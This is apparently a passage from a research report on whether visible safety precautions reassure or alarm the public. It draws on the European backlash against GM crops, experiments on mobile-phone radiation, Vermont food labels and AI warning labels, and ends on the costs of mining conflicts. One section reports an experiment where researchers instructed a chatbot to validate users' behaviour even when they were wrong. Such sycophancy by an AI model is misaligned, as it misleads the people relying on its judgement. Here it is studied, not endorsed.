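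Quaife collected this material while working on a doctoral thesis about something else, and only one interviewee volunteered that the price had been subsidised. Discounts and well-chosen shops are also ordinary ways to launch a new food. Still, the objection seriously weakens any claim that the label made British shoppers approve of genetic modification. It weakens the comparison with soya less, because that comparison is about what provokes a backlash, and a person who buys a can without thinking is not boycotting the technology, even if they haven't endorsed it. Durant and Lindsey found that the purée did not receive heavy, sustained critical coverage, even though some campaign groups opposed it from the start.

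Any goodwill the purée had earned did not last. In 1999 Sainsbury's and Safeway stopped selling it, as food companies across Britain removed genetically modified ingredients from their products. No regulator had found anything wrong with it, and no law required the supermarkets to withdraw it. Zeneca had labelled the purée and offered shoppers a choice, but by then the public was judging the whole technology, and Zeneca lost its market in a controversy that Monsanto's soya had done much to start.

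### Why Europeans turned against the crops

Durant and Lindsey describe British opinion as cautiously favourable in 1996 and disapproving by late 1999. Several things happened in between, and their effects are hard to separate.

In March 1996 the British health minister announced that a fatal human brain disease had probably come from cattle infected with BSE, or mad cow disease. The news damaged trust in official assurances about food. In January 1999 a quarter of newspaper articles about modified food also mentioned BSE or a related term, although the share later fell and averaged 13% over five months. But the purée kept selling well for months after the announcement, and Austria banned a modified maize in early 1997 even though it found no BSE in its own cattle until 2001. BSE probably made Europeans more likely to distrust modified food, but it was probably not necessary for the opposition.

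The most intense period of the British debate began with a disputed experiment. In August 1998 the food scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that genetically modified potatoes had damaged the immune systems of rats. He had not yet published the work, and his institute suspended him. On 12 February 1999 the Guardian published a letter from about twenty scientists who supported him, and modified food became Britain's main news story for more than a week. The potatoes were not on sale, so no company's safeguards had failed. Durant and Lindsey conclude that the letter triggered the debate, but that another event might have done so just as well because conditions were already so favourable.

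Those conditions had built up during 1998. The frozen food retailer Iceland removed genetically modified ingredients from its own products in April. In June the Prince of Wales called for a public debate on growing the crops, and in July the government's wildlife adviser, English Nature, asked for a three-year halt to commercial planting. The Daily Mail and the Express, which were competing fiercely for readers, both campaigned against the foods. In early February 1999 the Conservative opposition broke a long political consensus by demanding a moratorium. Durant and Lindsey describe a loop in which editors campaigned because they expected readers to agree, and the campaigns then strengthened readers' existing concern.

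A European regulation requiring labels on foods with modified soya or maize came too late to interrupt this process. It took effect on 1 September 1998, almost two years after the first mixed cargoes and five months before opposition peaked in Britain. Shoppers had already gone without a choice in 1996, and the rule gave food companies a strong reason to remove the ingredients rather than use an unpopular label.

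Another explanation is that farmers and seed companies received the benefits while consumers bore whatever risk there was. This fits the contrast between soya and the cheaper purée, and the ready acceptance of medicines such as insulin made by modified bacteria. But American consumers had no more to gain from modified soya than Europeans did. By 2001, according to Eichenwald and colleagues, modified ingredients may have been in more than half of American grocery products, mostly without labels. A lack of consumer benefit may therefore explain which products Europeans rejected, but not why Americans were so much less hostile.

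Farm and trade interests differed between Europe and the United States. Harbison recalled deep distrust in Europe in the 1980s, especially among politically powerful farmers, and Monsanto had begun to shift its attention towards Asia and Africa before Shapiro took over. A campaign against American soya and maize also suited some European producers, and the debate won organic farming many supporters. American trade officials made matters worse by publicly dismissing European worries as ignorance. But protectionism does not fully explain the opposition, because European companies also had much to lose. Zeneca was British, and the maize that Austria banned came from the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy.

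Green parties gave the opposition a route into government that it lacked in the United States. By mid-1999 Greens ran the environment ministries of Germany, France, Italy and Finland, and environment ministers voted on whether to approve new crops. In June of that year Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block further approvals. Of these five, only France and Italy had Green environment ministers, and Germany, which also had one, did not join them. Green parties probably strengthened a position that other parties had their own reasons to adopt.

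### Strict rules in Europe, light rules in America

Europe had early safeguards. In *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State for Environment*, an English High Court judgment, Johnson (2026) describes Britain's Environmental Protection Act of 1990. The Act prohibited anyone from releasing or selling a modified organism without first assessing the risk and informing the government, which in many cases also had to consent. A European directive of the same year set up a similar approval system for all member states. These laws were in force six years before the soya arrived, but they did not prevent a backlash. The United States had no special law of this kind, and its farmers planted far more of the crops.

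This is strong evidence against the simple claim that early rules prevent opposition, but weaker evidence that the rules caused opposition, because existing worry may have produced both the law and the later protest. Denmark, for example, passed a gene technology law in 1986, before anyone had a modified crop to sell.

The European system assessed risks to health and the environment, but it did not require labels on the soya or make American exporters keep modified grain separate, both of which its critics wanted. It could also overrule governments that objected, as it did with Ciba-Geigy's maize. The maize carried a gene for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin, and Burke's committee worried that the gene might pass to bacteria in the guts of animals that ate the maize unprocessed. The committee thought this unlikely but potentially serious, and it recommended against approval. Another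 British committee saw little risk. Britain and several other countries objected to the maize, with Britain voting against it, but the European Commission approved it. An approval system like this can add to distrust even if its decisions are scientifically sound.

The 1990 law did matter once opposition had grown, because it required companies to get permission before selling a new crop anywhere in Europe. The five governments together had enough votes to prevent a majority in favour, so they could block new crops without passing a ban. In the United States, opponents would have had to persuade Congress or a federal agency to create a new restriction. Supporters of the slowdown claim worry that a legal power meant for checking safety will become a means of stopping the product, as it did here.

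American regulators had a failure of their own in 2000, with a modified maize called StarLink. It produced an insecticidal protein that broke down unusually slowly in digestion, as some allergens do. In 1998 the EPA therefore allowed farmers to grow it for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food. The restriction depended on farmers and grain companies keeping StarLink apart from all other maize. In September 2000 campaigners announced that tests had found it in taco shells sold by Kraft. Food companies eventually recalled more than 300 products, although StarLink had covered less than 1% of America's maize land.

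Federal health officials later tested people who had reported reactions and found no evidence that the protein had caused an allergy. The harm was mainly commercial. Grain companies had to test their supplies and lost some foreign buyers, and the maker, Aventis, gave up its permission to sell the seed. Eichenwald and colleagues wrote that the recall badly damaged the idea that self-regulation was enough. The limited approval was meant to reduce risk. Like the attempt to offer Europeans unmodified soya, it failed because the grain trade handled maize and soya in bulk and nobody had built a separate system for the modified kind.

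StarLink was also a trigger event that did not lead to a lasting restriction. The EPA stopped granting approvals for animal feed alone, which closed that gap. In January 2001 the FDA proposed requiring companies to submit safety information they had been supplying voluntarily, but it never completed the rule. Henry Miller, a former FDA official who supported the technology, declared in 2001 that "Food biotech is dead", but American farmers kept planting modified crops, expanding from about 30 million hectares that year to more than 70 million by 2019. European Union farmers grew about 110,000 hectares in 2019, nearly all of it insect-resistant maize in Spain. The American area was some 600 times larger, far more than the difference in available farmland can explain.

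Those figures measure deployment, but they can't be used to determine how much of the gap is due to law. In GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* (2026), a group of organic breeders, farmers and food businesses attributes the tiny area planted in Europe to opposition from consumers and the market. The group opposes the technology and has a case to make, but the history of the purée supports its explanation. Shops can refuse to sell modified food before a government restricts it, and a European farmer allowed to grow a modified crop may still have no buyers.

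### The restriction and its partial repeal

The halt in Europe began without legislation. European authorities approved modified crops in 1998 and then no new ones until May 2004, when they allowed imports of a modified sweetcorn. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. Its panel found in 2006 that Europe had unduly delayed approvals through a moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe.

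While the halt lasted, the European Union wrote stricter laws. A 2001 directive replaced the one from 1990 and defined a modified organism as one whose genetic material someone has altered in a way that does not occur naturally. Two 2003 regulations required a safety assessment before sale and labels on all food and animal feed made from modified organisms. They also required each business in the supply chain to record where these products came from and who bought them (traceability). Supporters hoped the laws would make approvals possible again. They largely did for imports, and European farmers have since fed their animals large quantities of modified soya from the Americas, but those farmers have grown hardly any new modified crops.

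In 2015 the European Union allowed each member country to ban the cultivation of a genetically modified crop on its own territory, even if the crop had passed the European safety assessment. Governments could give reasons such as land use or farm policy, without having to show that the crop was dangerous. Seventeen countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wales, used this power within the year. The change was partly meant to break the deadlock by letting willing countries go ahead, but it also gave governments that opposed the crops a more secure legal basis for their bans.

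In July 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that the existing law on genetically modified organisms also covered gene-edited plants. Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species, and some of these changes could also arise through ordinary breeding. The European Commission notes that legislators wrote the law in 2001, before these techniques emerged. The Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and the European Parliament gave final approval on 17 June 2026.

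The new regulation divides gene-edited plants into two categories, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials confirm that a plant qualifies, most rules on modified organisms no longer apply to it. Seed bags must still carry a label, but food in shops does not need one. Category 2 plants have larger or more complicated changes. They still need a risk assessment, authorisation, labels and traceability, and a country may still ban their cultivation.

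Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticidal substances cannot enter category 1, however small the change to their DNA. Monsanto's soya and Ciba-Geigy's maize had these traits. Parliament requested the exclusion, according to EUbusiness' *Euro-Parliament gives final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* (2026). The crops that might benefit from the reform include low-gluten wheat, drought-tolerant maize and disease-resistant potatoes, so the European Union has relaxed its rules mostly for products that were not part of the dispute in the 1990s. Crops with genes from unrelated species remain under the old rules. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) adds that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no equivalent route, and that organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

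The regulation making this limited change entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, ten years after the court ruling that prompted it. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that the Slovak government is already suing the European Parliament and the Council over the regulation, and that a German association of organic plant breeders has brought a separate case.

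England had moved sooner, after Britain left the European Union. A 2023 law took some gene-edited plants and animals out of the old system, and rules made in 2025 let companies sell food from these plants without a compulsory label. An advocacy group, two organic farmers and a food journalist challenged the rules, arguing that they could no longer reliably avoid such food. The High Court decided in their favour on 4 June 2026. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the judge found the rules irrational because officials had wrongly told the minister that his powers were narrower than they were. The court did not rule that the food was dangerous or that labels were compulsory. *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reported that judges would consider in November what should happen to the rules, so the dispute over labelling was still unresolved thirty years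 after the soya arrived.

### What the case implies about safeguards

The delay a developer should accept to avoid a restriction depends partly on how long the restriction would last. At a 10% discount rate, a halt of five and a half years, roughly the length of the European moratorium, costs about 42% as much as a permanent one. Europe's restriction on growing the main modified crops has already lasted 28 years, which raises the figure to 94%. But it covered only Europe, and Monsanto continued to earn money in the Americas. For a company that sells worldwide, the share of profit at risk was much smaller than the 80% assumed in the earlier examples, so only a shorter delay would have been worth accepting to avoid the ban.

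More laboratory testing probably would not have prevented the opposition. The soya passed its British safety review, and neither BSE nor Pusztai's potatoes had anything to do with the products on sale. Europeans resented the soya mainly because they could not refuse it. The measure most likely to have helped was a separate supply of ordinary soya from 1996, with labels that let people choose. That would have been expensive, and Zeneca could not have provided it, because Monsanto and the American grain trade controlled the supply. Such a safeguard protects an industry only if the companies that cause the most resentment adopt it too.

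It is also impossible to know whether such a supply would have been enough. Monsanto's change of strategy, the American policy, BSE, the soya and the rise of Green parties all came within a decade, so their effects in Europe cannot be separated. In the United States, Monsanto sold the same unlabelled soya under lighter rules and met no lasting ban, which is another reason to doubt any confident answer. Early caution might have saved part of the European market for Monsanto, but in the United States it would have delayed crops that farmers adopted without it.

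## Whether people read a safeguard as reassurance or as a warning

The American officials who decided in 1992 not to require labels on genetically modified food feared that labels would alarm shoppers. The campaigner Jeremy Rifkin, by contrast, thought that tests and labels would have weakened opposition to the food. Psychologists have tested both ideas, mostly in experiments about radiation from mobile phones.

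*The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) sets out two hypotheses about how people react to precautions. One is that a precaution increases trust in the people who manage a risk, which makes the public feel less threatened. The other is that people take the precaution as a sign that the danger is real and so feel more threatened, a reaction called the warning effect.

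The two reactions can occur in the same person, and a short calculation shows which would win. Suppose somebody thinks a technology is dangerous with probability q. They also think that a company would take a certain precaution with probability a if the technology were dangerous and b if it were safe. When they learn that the company has taken it, Bayes' rule changes their estimate to

q′ = aq / (aq + b(1 − q))

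Suppose seeing a precaution changes a person's estimate of the probability that a technology is dangerous from q to q′. If they believe the precaution leaves only a share s of the harm, the harm they expect goes from q to sq′, as a fraction of the harm from a dangerous technology with no precaution. As an invented example, let the chance of seeing the precaution be a = 0.8 if the technology is dangerous and b = 0.2 if it is safe, and let s = 0.5. A person who starts at 5% then raises their estimate of danger to 17%, and the harm they expect rises to 8.7%. A person who starts at 60% raises their estimate to 86%, but the harm they expect falls to 43%. With these numbers, the precaution alarms anyone who starts below one third and reassures anyone who starts above it.

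If the law makes every company take the precaution, a equals b and people learn nothing about the product from the precaution. Only the reassurance remains, though people may still wonder why lawmakers wanted the rule. Few people reason this neatly, but the calculation separates two beliefs that researchers can ask about: how dangerous the technology is, and how much danger is left after the precaution.

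### Experiments on mobile-phone radiation

Phone radiation suits this question because scientists have established no harm to health below the legal exposure limits, yet many authorities still advise people to reduce their exposure. In October 2003 Wiedemann and Schütz recruited 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria. Everyone read a short text about the debate over "electrosmog", in which an international radiation commission considered existing limits adequate. Randomly chosen groups also read about one of three precautions:

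- The commission recommended keeping exposure from phones as low as possible.
- Many local communities demanded that nobody build phone masts near schools, day care centres or hospitals.
- Switzerland had tightened its exposure limits by a factor of ten in places where people spend a long time.

All the participants then rated how threatened they felt, from 1 to 7. The groups that had read about a precaution felt more threatened on average than the group that had not, and chance alone would produce differences that large less than 1% of the time. The effect was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Individually, the masts and the Swiss limits had statistically significant effects, while the effect of the advice to keep exposure low was just short of significance. Before the experiment, the groups had given similar ratings to other risks such as nuclear power and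 smoking, so the precaution groups probably weren't more fearful to begin with.

A second experiment, in March 2004, had 84 participants. The precaution this time was that many local authorities wanted residents to help choose sites for phone masts. Participants who read about this had less trust that the authorities were protecting public health. They also felt slightly more threatened, but that difference was not statistically significant.

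These results are the best-known evidence for the warning effect, but the wording of the texts weakens them. Only the sentence about Switzerland described a precaution already in place, and it protected the Swiss. The others described recommendations or demands. An Austrian who reads that Swiss limits are ten times stricter, or that towns are demanding more distance from schools, has some reason to feel less protected than before. So the experiments may show how people react to hearing that others have or want more protection, not to hearing that they have received it themselves.

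Later, larger studies found weaker evidence that people read precautions as a warning. *When precaution creates misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) pooled experiments from nine countries that presented several kinds of precaution in different ways. The results varied by country and only partly supported the warning effect. They did not support the idea that telling people about existing precautions would reassure them.

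In 2020 Christoph Boehmert and two colleagues reviewed the experiments published up to then on precautionary advice about electromagnetic fields. According to *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025), the review found that such advice had no significant effect on fear of the fields in general but slightly increased fear of phones and masts in particular, and that the findings on trust conflicted. The 2025 paper also reports a new experiment with 1,448 Germans and Greeks, in which advice on using a phone raised only one measure of perceived risk, and only in Germany.

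The largest recent experiment is also from Germany and Greece. Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF-EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, randomly assigned 2,169 adults to read one of three texts. The basic text stated that there was no evidence of harm below the legal limits, although some uncertainty remained. The second added simple advice on reducing exposure from one's own phone. The third also explained the difference between precaution against unproven risks and prevention of known ones. The table gives average answers on scales from 1 to 7.

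| Question | Basic text | With simple advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about phones and masts | 3.31 | 3.44 | 3.61 |
| Danger of phones if you take no precautions | 3.90 | 4.26 | 4.34 |
| Danger of phones if you take precautions | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.27 |
| Trust in radiation authorities | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.37 |
| Confidence in reducing your own exposure | 4.54 | 5.08 | 5.09 |

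The simple advice did not significantly increase worry or reduce trust. By a rough calculation from the published averages, the data are compatible with a rise in worry of up to about 0.3 points, so there may be a small warning effect. The second and third rows show the two beliefs from the calculation above. People who read the advice thought phones more dangerous without precautions, as we would expect from a warning effect, but their view of the danger with precautions hardly changed. They had learned of both a risk and a way to reduce it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

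The researchers had expected the longer explanation to calm people, but its readers scored significantly higher than readers of the basic text on all three measures of risk. They may have thought harder about the subject, since they spent about 9 minutes on the survey and the basic group spent 6.5. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* (Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues, 2018) mentions an earlier study in which people tended to feel more at risk after reading a brochure about electromagnetic fields, whether or not it contained precautions. Some of the apparent effect of precautions may therefore come from drawing attention to the subject. This explanation is less convincing for the 2005 results, because the groups' texts differed by only a sentence.

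Boehmert and colleagues also tested whether precautionary advice makes people feel ill. Their 137 participants read official German information about Wi-Fi, with or without advice to reduce exposure, and then sat in front of a fake transmitter. Those who read the advice reported no more symptoms than the others.

Nationality mattered far more than the wording of any text. Greeks rated their worry at 4.30 and Germans at 2.55, a gap almost six times the largest difference between the texts. Greece also has stricter exposure limits than Germany. Comparing the two countries can't by itself show that strict limits frighten people, because a frightened public may equally have led the Greek government to adopt them.

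### Vermont's food labels

Vermont's labels on genetically engineered food are the main real-world case in which visible safeguards seem to have reduced opposition. A state law required the labels from 1 July 2016, with plain wording such as "produced using genetic engineering". A federal law overrode it before the end of that month, but the labels remained on many packages for months. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, combined 7,871 survey answers from before and after labeling began and reported that the labels reduced opposition by 19%.

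Their method, called difference-in-differences, is the before-and-after comparison with a control group described earlier. Before the labels, Vermont's average score for opposition was 3.854 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average in the rest of the United States was 3.229. Afterwards the scores were 3.617 and 3.273. The estimated effect is therefore

(3.617 − 3.854) − (3.273 − 3.229) = −0.281

That is about 7% of the score Vermont would otherwise have had. The 19% comes from a model that also allows Vermont and the rest of the country to follow different trends. Opposition in Vermont had been rising before the labels arrived, and under this model it would have kept rising without them, so the estimated fall due to the labels is larger, at 0.594. Dividing this by the predicted score of 3.077 after labelling gives 19%. This is a change in the average score, not the share of opponents who changed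 their minds.

The individual surveys show how much depends on timing.

| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the United States | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| November 2016 (labels on sale) | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 (labels on sale) | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Opposition in Vermont peaked just before the labels appeared, fell sharply soon afterwards, and had returned almost to its 2014 level by the following March. Using only the March 2014 survey from before the labels and the March 2017 survey from after them gives an estimated effect of −0.03, which is practically zero. The labels may have reversed a real rise in opposition, for example if people worried about the coming change and relaxed when they saw it. The peak may also have come from an unusual sample or a passing scare that would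 have faded anyway.

The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters told telephone interviewers whether they supported or opposed modified ingredients in the food supply. People elsewhere answered an online question about how concerned they were that modified food was a health hazard. Subtraction removes a constant difference between the questions, but an event that changed people's support without changing their concern about health would distort the result. The basic weakness is that only one state introduced labels. Thousands of respondents make the averages more precise, but anything else that changed opinion in Vermont in 2016 would still look like an effect of the labels.

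Vermont therefore provides good evidence that plain labels did not cause the lasting alarm that American officials had feared. The evidence that the labels reassured people is much weaker. The tomato purée that British supermarkets labelled in 1996 also suggests that labels did not alarm shoppers, since it sold well.

### Protective suits and a vaccine pause

A safeguard's appearance can also frighten people. On 24 April 1987, Advanced Genetic Sciences sprayed a strawberry patch in Brentwood, California, with bacteria altered to protect plants from frost. It was the first authorised outdoor release of genetically engineered microbes. Baskin, who describes the test in *Testing The Future* (1987), watched from behind a fence with dozens of other reporters and television crew. The scientist Julie Lindemann put on a white plastic suit and a respirator, posed for the cameras with a garden sprayer,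 and finished spraying within half an hour.

California's agriculture department required the suit, which Baskin calls "admitted over-drama". Almost everyone considered the bacteria harmless. The company's scientists had only removed a gene, and the company was already selling the natural bacteria to ski resorts for making snow. Five days later, Steven Lindow of the University of California planted potatoes coated with similar bacteria near Tulelake. Modern Farmer's *The First GMO Field Tests* (2014) describes scientists spraying there that spring in suits and respirators while federal officials checked air monitors. Eichenwald and colleagues write that the pictures went around the world and caused widespread alarm.

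Nobody seems to have surveyed people before and after the pictures to measure that alarm, and much of the opposition came before the pictures. Lawsuits had delayed the trials for years. The 1988 Los Angeles Times article *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* reports that Monterey County had blocked an earlier proposal after the company failed to consult local officials. Federal regulators had also fined the company $13,000 for testing the bacteria outdoors without permission. Vandals pulled up most of the strawberry plants hours before Lindemann put on her suit.

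A year later the scientists repeated their trials, and neither the press nor the groups that had sued paid much attention. If the photographs had created a lasting fear of the bacteria, the new trials should have attracted more protest. The photographs may have done more damage to the public image of genetic engineering as a whole, but the evidence for that is mostly the recollections of people involved. Stephen Hall, a journalist who covered the trials in 1987, told Modern Farmer that the scene "must have looked scary", though he thought so much caution probably made sense the first time.

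On 13 April 2021 American health agencies recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's covid vaccine, after six women among the nearly seven million people who had received it developed a rare and severe kind of blood clot. The pause lasted ten days. In YouGov polls, the share of Americans who considered the vaccine safe fell from 52% just before the announcement to 37% just after it, while confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines changed little.

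People learned about the pause and the clots at the same time, so the polls cannot show how far confidence would have fallen if the agencies had reported the clots and continued vaccinating. The clots were also a real danger, and regulators later restricted the vaccine's use because of them, so the fall in trust may have been an accurate response to bad news. The damage stayed mostly with one product, which gives some support to the claim that early safety measures protect deployment. But that was the product whose safety the agencies were checking, and its maker bore the loss.

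### Warnings and official approval for AI

Recent experiments on AI find both reactions. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 participants talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as justified. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning with a statement that this harms relationships and well-being.

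The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the measure, and made people slightly less willing to use the chatbot again. These effects are small. With a difference of 0.15, about 44% of the people who saw a warning would still give a higher rating than the average person who saw none. The more severe warning did not reduce willingness to return more than the milder one did. Neither warning protected users from the chatbot's flattery, in that neither made them noticeably less likely to believe they were in the right.

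These warnings described a fault that the chatbot really had. Experiments on medical AI come closer to showing how people respond when told that a company has tested for a fault and corrected it. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Participants repeatedly chose between two visits whose features the researchers varied at random. The table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people would choose a visit.

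| Feature of the visit | Increase in chance of choosing it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist, rather than worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| Clinician present | 18.4 |
| Approval by the Food and Drug Administration | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | 7.8 |

The same features also raised trust in the diagnosis. This suggests that people read the safeguards as reassurance, but the design could not detect some kinds of warning effect. Both visits always used AI, and each description stated whether the system had approval. Participants who saw "no" beside one system and "yes" beside the other had an obvious reason to prefer the second. If the repeated mention of approval made them more nervous about medical AI in general, their choices would not show it.

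*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem. In one of its experiments, 340 American patients saw labels one at a time for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Some labels mentioned regulatory approval and others did not. Mentioning approval increased trust and the intention to use the app, as did mentioning oversight by a doctor. Across the four most influential kinds of information, the odds of a more favourable answer rose by 47–73%. Details of how the maker would manage safety had less influence. But the experiment compared two ways of checking for errors, so it did not test whether mentioning errors at all would frighten people.

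So official approval reassures people who are deciding whether to use a particular product. The flattery labels show that a warning about a known fault slightly reduces use. *Safety Nudges* (2026) reports a milder reaction to warnings shown during chats. Of 45 users, 38 said they had become more cautious but still found AI useful. Overall trust did not measurably change, although a trial this small could miss a modest fall.

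### Why the results differ

Inconsistency was an early explanation for the warning effect. If an authority calls the existing limits safe and then advises people to stay below them, listeners may conclude that the limits are not safe. The 2026 experiment in Germany and Greece was the first to measure how consistent readers found such texts, and its results contradicted this explanation. Readers rated the text with simple advice as more consistent than the basic text (5.34 against 5.05). The text with the longer explanation scored just as well for consistency, yet produced the most worry. Inconsistency does not account for these results, but it may still matter when it is obvious, as when a scientist wears a respirator to spray bacteria that her employer considers harmless.

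Control over one's own exposure fits the evidence better. The Innsbruck participants read about decisions that governments and commissions would make, while the Germans and Greeks in the later experiments learned what they could do with their own phones. The later participants' confidence that they could reduce their exposure rose by half a point. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that Vermont's labels may have worked by giving shoppers a similar sense of control. But Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly compare personal precautions with official ones. The early and late studies also differ in other ways, including the participants' ages and the twenty more years people had had to get used to mobile phones.

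A precaution should also seem more like a warning to people who didn't already know about the danger, because they learn of the danger from the precaution. Patients know that a diagnosis can be wrong, so approval addresses a doubt they already have. Similarly, *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes research suggesting that labels raise trust in a system only while people consider it fairly untrustworthy. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk on whether AI might destroy humanity. The median estimate of that risk rose from 50% to 70%, and it rose least among people who already knew the subject well. That survey had no comparison group and concerned a talk about danger, not a safeguard. However, in their 2025 experiment on phone radiation, Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues expected the warning effect to be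 weaker among people who took more interest in the topic, and found no such difference.

If familiarity matters, an AI developer risks less by announcing tests for errors or bias, which most users have heard of, than by announcing tests for whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. How the developer describes the danger may also matter more than the test itself. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a passage warning of AI's dangers substantially changed readers' views.

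How much a safeguard reassures people depends partly on who vouches for it. Bracic and colleagues found that patients valued approval from a federal agency and from a famous private hospital equally, so the public does not insist on government approval. But both institutions were independent of the company selling the product. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults, 43% thought rules drafted by the AI industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. Vague assurances may achieve little even when they come from a government. In a Belgian experiment described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust in public projects, and people's existing attitudes predicted that trust better.

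None of these experiments tested a company's announcement of its own safety tests, which is the usual form of voluntary safety in AI. Such an announcement could alarm people without reassuring them. They may discount the company's claim that its product is safe, because the company profits from the product, but believe its admission that there was a danger to test for. An outside evaluator would make the claim of safety more credible, but wouldn't make people less likely to infer that there was a danger.

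Even a real warning effect need not lead to a backlash. Most of these experiments measured opinions minutes after people read a text, and few people act on a slight increase in worry. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues report that only about one in three people who call phone radiation a risk in surveys find that it matters in their everyday lives. The people who pulled up the strawberry plants in Brentwood, by contrast, had been hearing about the bacteria for years.

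## What local acceptance is worth in mining and oil

People worried about a nearby mine can block the road to it, and the owner cannot move the ore elsewhere. Mining and oil companies therefore have good reason to work out what local acceptance is worth, and researchers have put figures on it.

### The idea of a social licence

A social licence is the continuing acceptance of a project by the people it affects, as distinct from its legal permit. Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, introduced the phrase to the industry at a World Bank meeting in 1997. A year earlier, waste from a copper mine that Placer Dome partly owned had flooded a river on the Philippine island of Marinduque. Cooney argued that a government permit no longer guaranteed that a company could open a mine or keep it running.

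Nobody issues a social licence or writes it down. Hoedl (2019), in *A social license for nuclear technologies*, calls the concept "nebulous" and observes that companies may discover they lack a licence only when they face a lawsuit or a protest. Researchers usually measure acceptance by survey. The consultants Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier ask residents how much they agree with statements about a company, and place the answers on a scale from refusal through acceptance and approval to a feeling of co-ownership.

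For *The paths to social licence to operate* (2014), Kieren Moffat and Airong Zhang surveyed residents of an Australian mining region twice to study where acceptance comes from. Residents who trusted the company were more willing to accept its operations. Their trust depended partly on the mine's effects on local services, but also on how fairly they thought the company treated them and how well their dealings with its staff had gone. These are all residents' own ratings, though, so someone who dislikes the company for another reason may rate it low on both fairness and trust.

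Hoedl describes pulp mills that used to design an expansion, obtain the permits and then present the finished plan to the town, where opponents challenged the permits in court. Later the mills asked residents about their concerns before hiring engineers. Many residents worried less about health than about smells and visible steam, and the engineers could design a plant that gave off no steam. Purely technical safety work would probably have missed the concern about steam. Legal challenges fell sharply and the mills finished their projects sooner. Nobody compared them with mills that kept the old process, but early consultation plausibly explains the change, since residents had less to object to by the time regulators saw the plans.

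Critics dismiss the social licence as a public-relations term, with good reason, because it is vague. People disagree about whether the nearest village, everyone downstream or the whole country has the right to grant it. They also have no agreed test for it, so a company can commission a friendly survey and announce that it has a licence. And if protest is the only sign that the licence is missing, the missing licence can't explain the protest. Some people in the oil industry object instead that the idea lets local residents veto legally approved projects. The best evidence on what acceptance is worth comes from blockades, delays and share prices, which are easier to observe than consent.

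### How conflict becomes cost

*Costs of company-community conflict in the extractive sector* (Davis and Franks, 2014) describes a sequence many mining companies have been through. Waste leaks from a dam and harms people's health or livelihoods. Their complaints turn into protests and roadblocks, and security guards may then respond heavy-handedly and injure or kill someone.

*Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* (Franks, Davis and colleagues, 2014) examines 50 prolonged or escalated conflicts over mines. Opponents blockaded the project in 25 of them, at least one person died in 21, and the company suspended or abandoned the project in 15. The parties argued most often about pollution and access to water and other natural resources. The underlying disputes were about who would share in the benefits and whether the company had consulted people properly. Most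 conflicts began with campaigns and formal complaints, so companies usually had time to respond before any blockade.

The researchers also held 45 confidential interviews, mainly with people at mining, oil and gas companies. Lost production during delays was the cost interviewees mentioned most often, and it grew as projects advanced.

| What the conflict stopped | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Early exploration | About $10,000 a day |
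| Advanced exploration, with drilling | Up to $50,000 a day |
| An operation that lost a few power lines | $750,000 a day |
| A major mine costing $3–5 billion to build | About $20 million a week |

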